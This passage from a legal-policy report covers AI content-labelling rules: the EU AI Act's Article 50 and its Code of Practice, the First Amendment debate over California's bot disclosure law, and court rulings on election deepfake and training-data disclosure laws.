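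The European Commission's guidelines set a fairly high standard for that exception. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including by checking facts. A spelling check or a quick approval does not count, and the exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. This will be hard to enforce because careful and careless reviews can produce identical articles. But the Commission does ask publishers to publicly disclose the name and contact details of whoever is responsible, so an authority has someone to question.

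The exception for criminal investigations applies to both kinds of content. The fifth paragraph requires every notice to be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure. Because this applies to each new viewer, a notice at the start of a long video may need repeating for people likely to join halfway through.

### The Code of Practice

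Article 50 states what marks and labels must achieve, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to achieve it. The Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to write the code, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The first draft came out on December 17, 2025 (Weil, *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission says the second draft was shorter and simpler, gave companies more flexibility, and promoted open standards and a common EU icon. The final version of June 10, 2026 is much more detailed than the first draft, which Garina describes as mostly structure and general commitments.

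*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks for two layers of marking on most content that can spread online. One is digitally signed metadata stating that AI made or altered the file. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin, meets the code's criteria. The other layer is a hidden watermark in the content itself.

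Plain text, such as an answer copied from a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, does not need one, because watermarks are too unreliable in short passages. Most social media posts are shorter than this. In the ballot measure example, a chatbot could write all 40,000 daily posts without marking any of them.

Providers that sign the code must also offer a free way to check for their marks. For plain text, they may limit access to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead. By February 2, 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use. People would then not have to guess which detector to use, as they do with California's separate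 tools.

The marks are supposed to survive screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. Until common benchmarks exist, companies may test the marks' durability by their own methods. A regulator can review the tests but will struggle to compare results across companies.

Deployers that sign the code must use a label whose main element is the capital letters "AI". They can use the EU icon, which is free and comes in three variants, or design an equivalent. The code encourages them to add whether AI generated or modified the content. People must be able to see the label at once, without clicking on anything. Sound recordings normally need a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, in the language of the recording or in English.

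The Commission found the code adequate on July 8, 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that finding the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing does not prove compliance, but authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

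About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and 266 by November 18, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models, as PPC Land points out. The November list does not include the image generator Midjourney or the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, although *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names ElevenLabs as a partner in Google's marking work. Article 50 binds companies whether or not they have signed.

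### From generator to reader

Suppose a journalist at a local newspaper asks a chatbot for a 400-word report on a town council's decision to close a car park. The chatbot's provider must make sure she knows she is using AI, watermark the text and offer a way to detect the watermark. If the report goes straight onto the newspaper's website, the newspaper, as the deployer, must label it as AI-made where readers will see the label from the start. If an editor checks the facts and the publisher takes responsibility for the report, it needs no label.

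A social network that carries the article has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. Readers of the reviewed version will see no sign that a machine wrote it, and they may be unable to check, because the provider can restrict its text detector to experts. A visible label on text therefore means that nobody has taken responsibility for checking what the machine wrote.

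Suppose a political consultancy clones a mayor's voice to make a 20-second clip in which she appears to admit taking a bribe. The provider of the voice software must mark the audio and, under the code, offer the public a free detector. The consultancy must disclose that the clip is AI-made, which under the code means a spoken disclaimer at the start. The disclaimer does not make the clip lawful, and the mayor can still rely on the laws that protect her voice and reputation.

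The consultancy posts the clip on a social network. The AI Act does not require the network to label the clip when passing it on. But the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest networks to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. If a private user cuts off the first three seconds and reposts the clip, listeners hear no disclaimer and depend on the hidden mark surviving and someone checking for it.

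If a private person had made the clip for her own purposes, no one would have had to add a disclaimer. The European Commission expressly exempts people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Garina understood the stricter draft guidelines to cover some individuals' public deepfakes on matters of public interest. The software's provider must still mark the audio, but this exemption is the largest gap in Article 50 for listeners, because a false recording can do the same harm whether a consultancy or a hobbyist made it.

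The same exemption covers a citizen who posts chatbot text about a ballot measure on her own account. If she posts it on behalf of an organisation that is a deployer, the organisation must label the posts unless it reviews them and takes responsibility for them.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

All of Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet the marking and detection duty. Deepfakes made before August 2 need no label, but older AI-written text needs one if it is published on or after that date.

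A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority and need not show a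 loss.

The Commission has kept adding signatories to the code since August, and it planned to launch two task forces in September to share good practice and improve the marks. The marking duty has applied to older systems for only a few days, so there is little enforcement experience to judge it by.

The marking duty should be fairly easy to enforce against large providers, because an inspector can generate a file and look for the mark. Enforcing the labelling duty against deployers is harder, because an authority that finds an unlabelled article must establish that AI wrote it and that nobody reviewed it properly.

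### Proportionality and volume

EU law treats a duty to label as a limit on freedom of expression that legislators may impose if they can justify it, whereas American courts ask whether the duty compels speech. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression. Article 52 permits limits that have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest.

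European lawmakers can therefore adjust a duty to the circumstances without showing that it is the least restrictive option in the American sense. For example, the rule for satire and art is lighter, which the European Commission justifies by the possible effect on freedom of expression and of the arts. The Commission also relies on proportionality to exempt some internal industrial documents from marking, because the cost would outweigh the small public benefit.

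This flexibility leaves deployers unsure what they must disclose, because they have to judge for themselves whether a work is evidently satirical or an edit changes a picture's meaning. A missing label can lead to a large fine, but Article 50 has no penalty for an unnecessary one, so cautious publishers will probably label too much.

Article 50 does not limit how much anyone may publish. Other EU laws affect volume but set no general cap. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to consider how automated use of their services adds to the risks they must assess. A platform could respond with a posting limit, but the law does not require one. The ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for direct marketing by automated calls, which prevents many unwanted calls but does not limit how many a company may make to people who have agreed.

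## Legal arguments over compelled disclosure

A European legislature may require a label if it can justify the requirement as proportionate. An American legislature also faces the First Amendment's restrictions on compelled speech, which is speech that the law forces someone to make. How those restrictions apply to bots depends partly on whether the First Amendment covers machine output.

### Is machine output speech?

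In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida doubted that a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's chatbot app, and he killed himself soon after a last exchange with one modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

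Conway relied on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a large language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought a chatbot's replies might lack human choice in the same way. Her order binds no other court and left the question open. The parties later settled, so no appeals court will rule on it in that case.

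*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, makes the case for protection at length, starting with the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back Communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to read a hostile government's magazine, they have a right to read a chatbot's answers, whatever produced them.

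Barthold also argues that AI companies act as editors, because they choose the training data, set the model's objectives and decide what it will refuse to do. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, the public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold answers Barrett's question by pointing to Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where each splash of paint would land but whose paintings the First Amendment surely protects.

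Pollock could look at a canvas before he sold it, but an AI company never sees most of its chatbot's replies, which weakens the comparison between them. The argument from listeners' rights avoids this problem, but it is stronger against bans than against labels, since a label usually takes nothing away from the reader.

Others read the First Amendment more narrowly. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, published by the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that the founders understood free speech as a natural right of individuals and that the Supreme Court is moving back towards that view. He likens a chatbot to an interactive search engine and stresses that *Moody* did not deal with feeds that respond only to user behavior. But the Court left that question open and did not rule against protection. Barthold describes an essay by John Ehrett and Brad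 Littlejohn that would deny business corporations any free speech rights. He replies that the government could then push around Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion page.

Most bots are easier First Amendment cases than Character Technologies' chatbots. If a program posts sentences that its owner wrote, those sentences are the owner's speech. Before large language models were common, Lamo and Calo found a rough consensus among scholars that the First Amendment covers bots that communicate with the public. Even Tim Wu, who would deny coverage to functional signals such as car alarms, would extend it to tweets and blog posts.

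According to *I Smell a Bot*, a *Houston Law Review* comment on SB 1001, a defendant who claims this protection may have to admit that he controlled the bot in order to show that its posts are his own speech. That admission could help a prosecutor prove that he meant to mislead people.

A required notice raises a First Amendment question even if the bot's output is not speech. Bread is not speech, but a nutrition label consists of words the government makes the baker print. A court that shared Conway's doubts would still have to choose a test for the notice, though probably a lenient one.

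### Tests for a required notice

The government generally may not make people express a message they reject. New Hampshire, for example, could not force a driver to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plate. Businesses have less protection when they advertise. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

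Courts apply an easier test to required notices in advertising, under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. If a state forbade the online mattress shop to advertise through its chat program, Emma, a court would apply *Central Hudson*. If the state only required the shop to put "automated assistant" at the top of the chat, the court would apply *Zauderer*, and the state would very probably win.

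*Zauderer* does not cover every notice that a legislature calls factual. One federal appeals court accepted graphic warnings on cigarette packets as information, while another rejected them as an order not to buy the product. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make pregnancy centres tell their patients about abortion services. A statement that an account is automated is much less contentious, and even Barthold accepts that "I am not a human" is factual and uncontroversial when a chatbot says it.

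The harder question is whether *Zauderer* applies outside advertising. Barthold says it does not. He argues that a chatbot's answers, like a newspaper column, are not commercial speech even if people pay for them, so a general duty on chatbots to identify themselves should face strict scrutiny. He criticizes a Florida bill that would have required companion chatbots to tell minors, at the start of each conversation and every hour after that, that the chatbot was not human. He thinks an hourly notice would be too burdensome even under *Zauderer*'s easier test, though a weekly one might be acceptable. He also concedes that a legislature could perhaps stop chatbots from claiming to be human.

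Thayer expects courts to be more accepting of disclosure laws. He thinks laws that require AI systems to identify themselves, or require "AI generated" labels on images and articles, are unlikely to violate the First Amendment as long as they serve a substantial interest. He and Barthold would probably agree about Emma, because her notice concerns a sale. They would disagree about a notice on a chatbot that a teenager talks to for company, or on an AI-written essay about politics. Lower courts have not agreed on how far *Zauderer* extends.

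Opponents of bot disclosure can also cite *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Supreme Court applied a demanding test, even though fundraising is partly commercial, and struck the requirement down. *I Smell a Bot* distinguishes the case by wrongly describing the duty as one to name donors. A footnote in the ruling provides a better answer, because it allows a state to make fundraisers disclose that they are professionals. A notice that a speaker is a bot is more like that disclosure than like a report on the fundraiser's finances.

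### The right to speak anonymously

The First Amendment also protects anonymous speech. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that banned handbills without the name and address of the person responsible. The Court said that persecuted groups had often been able to criticize their oppressors only anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a similar Ohio law on campaign leaflets. A law that requires political speakers to identify themselves must be narrowly tailored to an overriding interest, but in *Citizens United* (2010) the Court upheld a requirement that campaign advertisements identify their sponsors.

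A bot notice discloses much less than the laws in these cases required. *I Smell a Bot* describes SB 1001 as a law that "only requires the puppet to acknowledge its strings". Someone who runs a bot that posts about a ballot measure can write "automated account" in the bot's profile and remain anonymous.

Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, takes the unusual position that the First Amendment protects the speech of AI systems themselves, so forcing a bot to admit that it is a bot is like forcing a person to give a name. He still considers SB 1001 constitutional because he thinks the interest in honest elections outweighs the bot's anonymity. He wrote while the bill was pending, but its central ban was already limited to sales and elections, as in the final law.

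### Labelled bots can still flood

Lamo and Calo raise four objections to bot disclosure laws, the first of which is that the laws fit their purpose badly. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Russian-controlled bots posted messages under the popular hashtag #guncontrolnow suggesting that stricter laws would not have prevented the attack. Labeling every one of those accounts would not have removed the posts from the hashtag. Bots can also make a politician look popular by following him, and few people check a list of followers for labels. A poor enough fit between the harm and the remedy can count against a law in court.

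*I Smell a Bot* replies that California's concern was deception. A legislative report on SB 1001 explains that disclosure should help users filter out misleading messages, and a notice is the most direct way to do that short of regulating the platforms. Jamie Williams, the lawyer who wrote both the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on bot labelling and EFF's letter against the early draft of the bill, concedes more. Williams accepts that labels will not stop foreign governments or people who manipulate platforms' algorithms, and hopes only that the law will make businesses and campaigns more honest about their bots.

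Williams's modest claim is also the safest one to make in court. The bill's history mentions Russian interference in the 2016 election, but a state that defended the law as a cure for such interference would have trouble showing that it works. The state would have a better case if it claimed only to stop buyers and voters from mistaking a program for a person. SB 1001 leaves flooding untouched, so the objection still holds as a matter of policy, but the law can probably survive it in court.

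### All bots or only some

Lamo and Calo's second objection concerns scope. A law that covers every bot would compel notices that serve no purpose and spoil lawful speech. They mention @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts ideas for strange stories and may or may not be automated. Readers' uncertainty about this is part of the work, so a notice would change the work, and the artist could not easily make the same point another way.

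Research can depend on concealment too. The political scientist Kevin Munger created Twitter bots that posed as black or white men and replied to people who had used a racial slur, reminding them that such language hurts real people. Use of the slur fell most when the rebuke came from an apparently white man with many followers. If the accounts had said they were bots, Munger could not have tested how the complainer's apparent race affected the result.

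If the law instead covers only some subjects, such as elections, it becomes content-based, and the state can no longer defend it as a neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speaking. The state must also define which political posts concern an election, which is hard to do clearly. When Minnesota banned "political" clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court struck down the ban partly because its scope was unclear.

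Lamo and Calo leave room for some disclosure laws. They advise legislatures to regulate one kind of bot at a time, starting with commercial bots, and to justify each rule separately. California's legislature had largely done this by the time their article came out. SB 1001 applies to artists and researchers only if they want to sell something or sway a vote, so it avoids the objection that it covers too much but remains open to the objection that it depends on content.

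The law's defenders deal with that problem in different ways. Williams offers the law as a template because it targets consumer fraud and political manipulation and leaves parody alone, but tests it against the standard for time, place and manner rules, for which it probably does not qualify. *I Smell a Bot* argues that the law regulates how people communicate rather than what they say, since a bot may express any view once it discloses that it is a bot. This shows that the law is neutral between viewpoints, but not that it is neutral between subjects, and the comment itself acknowledges that bots that don't discuss sales or politics need no notice.

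Weaver's defence is sounder. He accepts that narrowing the bill moved it from intermediate scrutiny to a stricter test, which he calls exacting scrutiny, but argues that it still passes. The Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on election advertisements because they don't limit campaigning or stop anyone from speaking, and the same is true of a bot notice. This argument supports the part of SB 1001 that covers elections, while *Zauderer* supports the part that covers sales. It could fail because campaign disclaimers identify who paid for an advertisement, which voters may care about more than whether a program posted it.

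*I Smell a Bot* also suggests that California could avoid this difficulty by dropping the election half of its bot law and counting web traffic as a commercial transaction. The change would target people like the Macedonian website owners who earned advertising money from false stories about American politics. A prosecutor could then pursue someone who used a bot to spread such stories for clicks, without proving that the person wanted to change anyone's vote.

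The proposal would remove the most vulnerable part of the law, but the law would also stop covering some cases. The organiser with 1,000 bots posting about a ballot measure would no longer be covered, because the bots earn no money. A satirist whose bot poses as human and links to a page with advertisements might be covered for the first time.

### The power to punish fraud

The First Amendment does not protect fraud, and SB 1001 applies only to people who intend to mislead, so its supporters can argue that it uses a power the state already has. *I Smell a Bot* argues that this defense probably works for deceptive sales, but that an intent requirement does not by itself exempt a law from First Amendment review. It also argues that California cannot treat the whole law as a rule against unprotected speech, because the law also covers elections.

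The distinction makes sense because lying is not always fraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court protected a man who lied about receiving a military honour. A fraudster lies to get money or something else of value. When Emma tells a customer that she has slept on the mattress for two years, the shop is lying to make a sale. A bot that pretends to be a neighbour to win a vote takes no money or property from the voter, so the state needs a different justification, such as protecting elections.

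The argument that SB 1001 regulates fraud is stronger if courts read the law to require both an intent to hide that the speaker is a bot and an intent to deceive people about the content of the message. A shop that only hides its bot's identity has not cheated anyone about the product. This reading is the safest under the First Amendment, but it is also the hardest to enforce because the state would have to prove both intents.

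### Proving that you are human

Lamo and Calo's third objection is that enforcing a disclosure law could unmask anonymous human speakers. They imagine a Twitter account that often posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One politician, who is up for re-election, notices that the account keeps sending his followers variations on the same complaint and reports it to a prosecutor as an undisclosed bot. The prosecutor can investigate only by finding out who runs the account. If a person turns out to be writing the posts, she has broken no law but has lost the anonymity that *Talley* and *McIntyre* protect, and the politician may learn her name.

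When Lamo and Calo wrote, a person could often show she was not a bot by holding a conversation, because most bots could not. Current chatbots converse fluently, so conversation no longer proves that someone is human. Some people would lose a great deal if they had to show identification instead. Williams mentions journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence. Williams also cites a 2018 news report about a Tennessee woman who was caught up in a crackdown on bots because she tweeted so often.

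Weaver thinks that worries about anonymity are misplaced for commercial and political bots, because a programmer can use an anonymous account to post by hand anything they want a bot to say. This is a fair answer for people who run bots, but it does not help a person wrongly accused of being a bot.

Weaver's proposed redraft would make the user's position worse in one respect, by restoring the platforms' duty to investigate reported bots. He regrets that California removed this duty because he thinks the state lacks the resources to enforce the law alone. He would give platforms 96 or 120 hours instead of 72, and have them suspend accounts instead of removing them, so that a person could contact the platform and correct a mistake. These changes would reduce the damage from errors, but the user would probably still have to identify herself to correct one. *I Smell a Bot* also calls for future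 laws to hold social networks responsible for the bots they carry, which would create the same pressure on users to identify themselves.

Lamo and Calo propose that the law provide a safe way for speakers to answer an accusation that they are bots. A platform or another third party could certify that an account belongs to a person, and the law could penalize people who make false reports to silence someone. Proof of personhood would provide this certification if it worked reliably, but the law would have to require prosecutors to accept it, or they could still demand the speaker's name.

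Legislators could also borrow a procedure from the courts. Under a New Jersey standard that many American courts follow in some form, a defamation plaintiff who wants to unmask an anonymous critic must try to notify the critic, identify the statements, produce evidence for every element of the claim, and then persuade the court that the harm justifies the unmasking. If courts applied the same steps to bot cases, the politician in the example would need more than a suspicion based on repetitive posts.

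SB 1001 avoids most of this objection because it does not require platforms to check anyone, so it gives them no reason to demand identification. It also requires proof of intent, which should discourage investigations based only on an account's habits. But it has no procedure for someone wrongly accused, and a prosecutor could still ask a platform for that person's identity.

### Censorship after tagging

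The last objection is that a notice makes bot speech easier to suppress. Once every bot has to carry a tag, a platform can find and block them all at once. Williams points out that many platforms' terms already ban bots, so an artist who obeys a disclosure law may lose their account. Lamo and Calo also worry that if bots criticize a foreign government, its officials could order platforms to block everything with the tag, without having to work out which accounts are automated.

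American courts would probably not strike down a law for this reason, because private platforms would do the blocking. Lamo and Calo accept that courts may not treat a disclosure law's indirect effects as a violation. The objection is better addressed to legislators deciding what kind of tag to require.

SB 1001 does well by that measure because it covers few bots and lets their operators choose the wording. "I'm an automated assistant" in one profile and "this account runs itself" in another would both comply. Software cannot sort these varied notices as easily as standard tags. The objection is stronger against the machine-readable marks that the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act require.

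But labels that make bots easier to censor also help platforms control flooding. A platform that can identify labelled bots can exclude them from trending topics and follower counts without removing any posts, which weakens Lamo and Calo's own objection that labelled bots can still flood online discussion. SB 1001's loosely worded notices do little to help platforms identify bots, and operators who ignore the law provide no notice.

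## Court rulings on AI label laws

Judges have begun to apply these First Amendment arguments to AI label laws. The fullest record comes from *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to two California laws on election deepfakes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. California lost on both laws, but only one of the rulings was based on free speech.

### The Harris video and AB 2839

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", released a fake campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk shared the video on X, where his post drew more than 100 million views, and Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in such an advertisement should be illegal. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bills. The Babylon Bee, a satirical site, and the humorist Kelly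 Chang Rickert later joined the case.

The first law, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly and with malice distributing certain deceptive election material. It covered digitally made or altered sound and pictures that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The ban applied to material that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also applied to fakes of officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban ran for 120 days before any California election and, except for fakes of candidates, for 60 days afterwards.

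The law was therefore mainly a ban, and only a few speakers could avoid it by adding a label. Candidates could post fakes of themselves if they labelled them. Satirists could post a convincing fake if it carried the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text in the video. A campaign group that made a serious advertisement with an opponent's cloned voice could not avoid the ban by labelling it. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the bill originally exempted satire outright, but the legislature replaced that exemption with the labelling rule.

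Anyone who received a prohibited video could sue for damages, even against a person who had only reposted it.

### Why the label was too big

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in October 2024 (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He applied strict scrutiny to the ban because it singled out election speech, and found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections.

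The judge considered the label separately. The type-size rule made Kohls's video almost unviewable because the notice covered the whole frame. If a satirist opens with a three-word title across the width of the screen, for example, the eleven-word notice in the same type needs about four lines and has to stay there until the video ends.

California asked Mendez to judge the label under exacting scrutiny, a milder test that courts apply to disclosures about campaign money. He replied that the label would fail that test too, and even the test for commercial speech, because a notice that fills the screen drowns out the message. The Supreme Court had objected to oversized notices in *NIFLA*, the pregnancy centre case.

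Mendez left one notice requirement in force. It required audio-only recordings to carry a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes, and he thought this reasonable on its face. He also wrote that labelling requirements could be constitutional if legislators tailored them narrowly enough. In 2024 he seemed to object more to the size of the label than to labelling itself.

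The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the final judgment issued that August, is much less encouraging to legislators. Mendez now held that strict scrutiny applies to any compelled notice on non-commercial speech, even a purely factual one. California offered to drop the type-size rule and keep the rest of the label. Mendez refused because the label would still be required for satire and candidates' videos of themselves, but not for more harmful fakes intended to deceive. He also struck down the spoken notice for a similar reason, since it applied only to candidates.

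A legislature could answer that last objection by requiring a label on every deceptive fake. But the requirement would still have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and Mendez's other point about satire, that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", would still apply.

### Satire that people believe

California argued that the plaintiffs had nothing to fear from AB 2839, because parody does not pretend to be an authentic record. But the state had said in an earlier brief that a voter who came across the Harris video could have concluded it was real. Mendez also had evidence that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' jokes for fact, and the law did not exempt a video merely because its maker meant it as a joke.

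At the hearing, Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, and the lawyer took no position. Mendez found the law unconstitutionally vague, partly because a satirist could hardly classify a new video if the state could not classify the one that had prompted the law. Another reason was that nobody can say in advance what will harm a candidate's prospects. For example, a fake video in which a candidate promises open borders might lose votes in one district and win them in another.

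The difficulty will recur in any law that exempts satire. Good parody imitates its target closely, and the closer the imitation, the more likely some viewers are to believe it and the more its maker needs the exemption.

### California's defence of the ban

California argued mainly that the First Amendment does not protect knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and it compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws. Mendez answered that those laws require an actual injury, while AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. He added that defamation law lets the injured person sue, not everyone who sees the statement.

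He went further in 2024, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to argue that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. That is a broad reading of the case. *Sullivan* bars libel suits on behalf of the government as an institution, but an official can still sue over a deliberate lie that damages him personally. A fake in which a named mayor admits to taking a bribe is closer to that kind of lie, which defamation law already covers.

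AB 2839 also treated flattering and damaging fakes differently. It let a supporter invent footage of a candidate rescuing a child but barred an opponent from inventing footage of the same candidate kicking a dog. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which courts tolerate even less than discrimination by subject.

Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections and that political deepfakes threaten it. The evidence included the 2024 robocalls in New Hampshire that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the primary. But California could not show that milder measures would fail. The alternatives Mendez listed were fact-checking, public education, existing laws on defamation and privacy, a law limited to false statements about when and how to vote, and a right to sue limited to candidates actually harmed by a falsehood.

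The evidence on fact-checking was thin on both sides. The plaintiffs' expert testified that platforms were already adopting Community Notes (X's system of user-written notes) and the chatbot Grok. This shows that the tools are in use, but not that they would catch a convincing fake the night before a vote. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Under strict scrutiny the government has the burden of proof, so a court must strike down the law if the evidence is evenly balanced.

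California did not appeal. The judgment bars the Attorney General and the Secretary of State from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs but does not protect anyone else. Another satirist could in principle still be sued under the law, though they could cite Mendez's ruling in their defense.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

The second law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. As described in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), it required each platform to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election fakes and to answer every report within 36 hours. Platforms had 72 hours to remove content that met the law's definition or, for some content and periods, to label it as manipulated and "not authentic". They also had to find and remove copies of anything they had taken down. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors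 could ask a court to order a platform to comply.

This duty resembles the one California removed from its bot disclosure bill in 2018, which also had a 72-hour deadline. Both raised the worry that a platform could be sued for leaving up a fake but not for removing a genuine post. X publishes about 170 billion posts a year, and a reviewer might need to know what at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections had said.

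X's brief cites a five-second clip of JD Vance that an account supporting Harris posted during the 2024 campaign. In it, Vance said that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stopped just before he added that this was not true of him or Donald Trump. It is unclear whether the law covered the clip, because every word was real but the cut changed the meaning.

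In August 2025 Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, without deciding the free speech question. Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. He reasoned that removing a post is a publisher's decision and that adding a label is similar to editing. The reporting duty depended on the removal and labeling duties, so he found that Section 230 overrides it too. He barred enforcement against X and the video site Rumble, and California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service that Section 230 covers. That agreement ends if the appeals court sets the judgment aside.

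California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (No. 25-6138). MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the court in January 2026 to reinstate the law. The platforms answered in March. No decision was known as of early December.

The state makes three main arguments in its brief, according to its opponents. It argues that AB 2655 does not treat a platform as a publisher, because the law leaves the platform no discretion over prohibited content. It also argues that platforms only have to respond to reports, not search for fakes, and that any penalty comes from breaking a state law, not from a decision about publishing.

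The first argument is weak. Newspapers would still be publishers if a law ordered them to drop certain letters, and the Ninth Circuit has held that Section 230 covers decisions to remove content. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), filed by two groups that oppose the law, adds that the argument harms the state's case elsewhere, because California admits to removing discretion that the First Amendment protects. The second argument is stronger as a description of the reporting system, but it does not fit the duty to find copies. The third would leave little of Section 230, since every statute can be described as a duty to obey the law.

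If the Ninth Circuit nevertheless sides with California on Section 230, the First Amendment question would matter again. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, asks the court in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) to uphold the judgment on that ground as well. It notes that California conceded in the trial court that strict scrutiny applies to AB 2655, and that the state's own expert called research on how political deepfakes affect viewers "limited".

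If the Section 230 ruling stands, western states will struggle to make platforms label what their users post, whether about elections or any other subject. The ruling does not protect the person who made the post, and platforms can still label posts by choice. YouTube still carries Kohls's video, with a notice that it contains altered or synthetic content. From January 2027, AB 853 will require large platforms in California to show the origin data attached to files. A platform could argue that this requirement also interferes with publishing. The state could reply that the platform is only passing on information that arrived with the file.

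### Hawaii and other states

In January 2026 a federal court in Hawaii blocked a similar law, also at the Babylon Bee's request. Hawaii's 2024 statute barred people from distributing deceptive fakes of candidates during an election year unless the fakes carried a disclaimer. Any speaker could use that exception, so the statute was closer to a pure labelling duty than AB 2839 was, and the ruling against it is a worse sign for election labels. Alliance Defending Freedom cites the ruling alongside Mendez's as support for striking down AB 2655.

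Disputes over political media reached courts in two more states later in the year. A plaintiff sued in New Mexico in August, and in September a court in Montana ruled in a case about a political mailer.

### Training data

California has had more success in court with a disclosure law unrelated to elections. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued that the law compelled it to speak and forced it to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues.

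xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has urged the court to uphold the refusal, saying that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency. That is the language of intermediate scrutiny, so the state is relying on the easier test.

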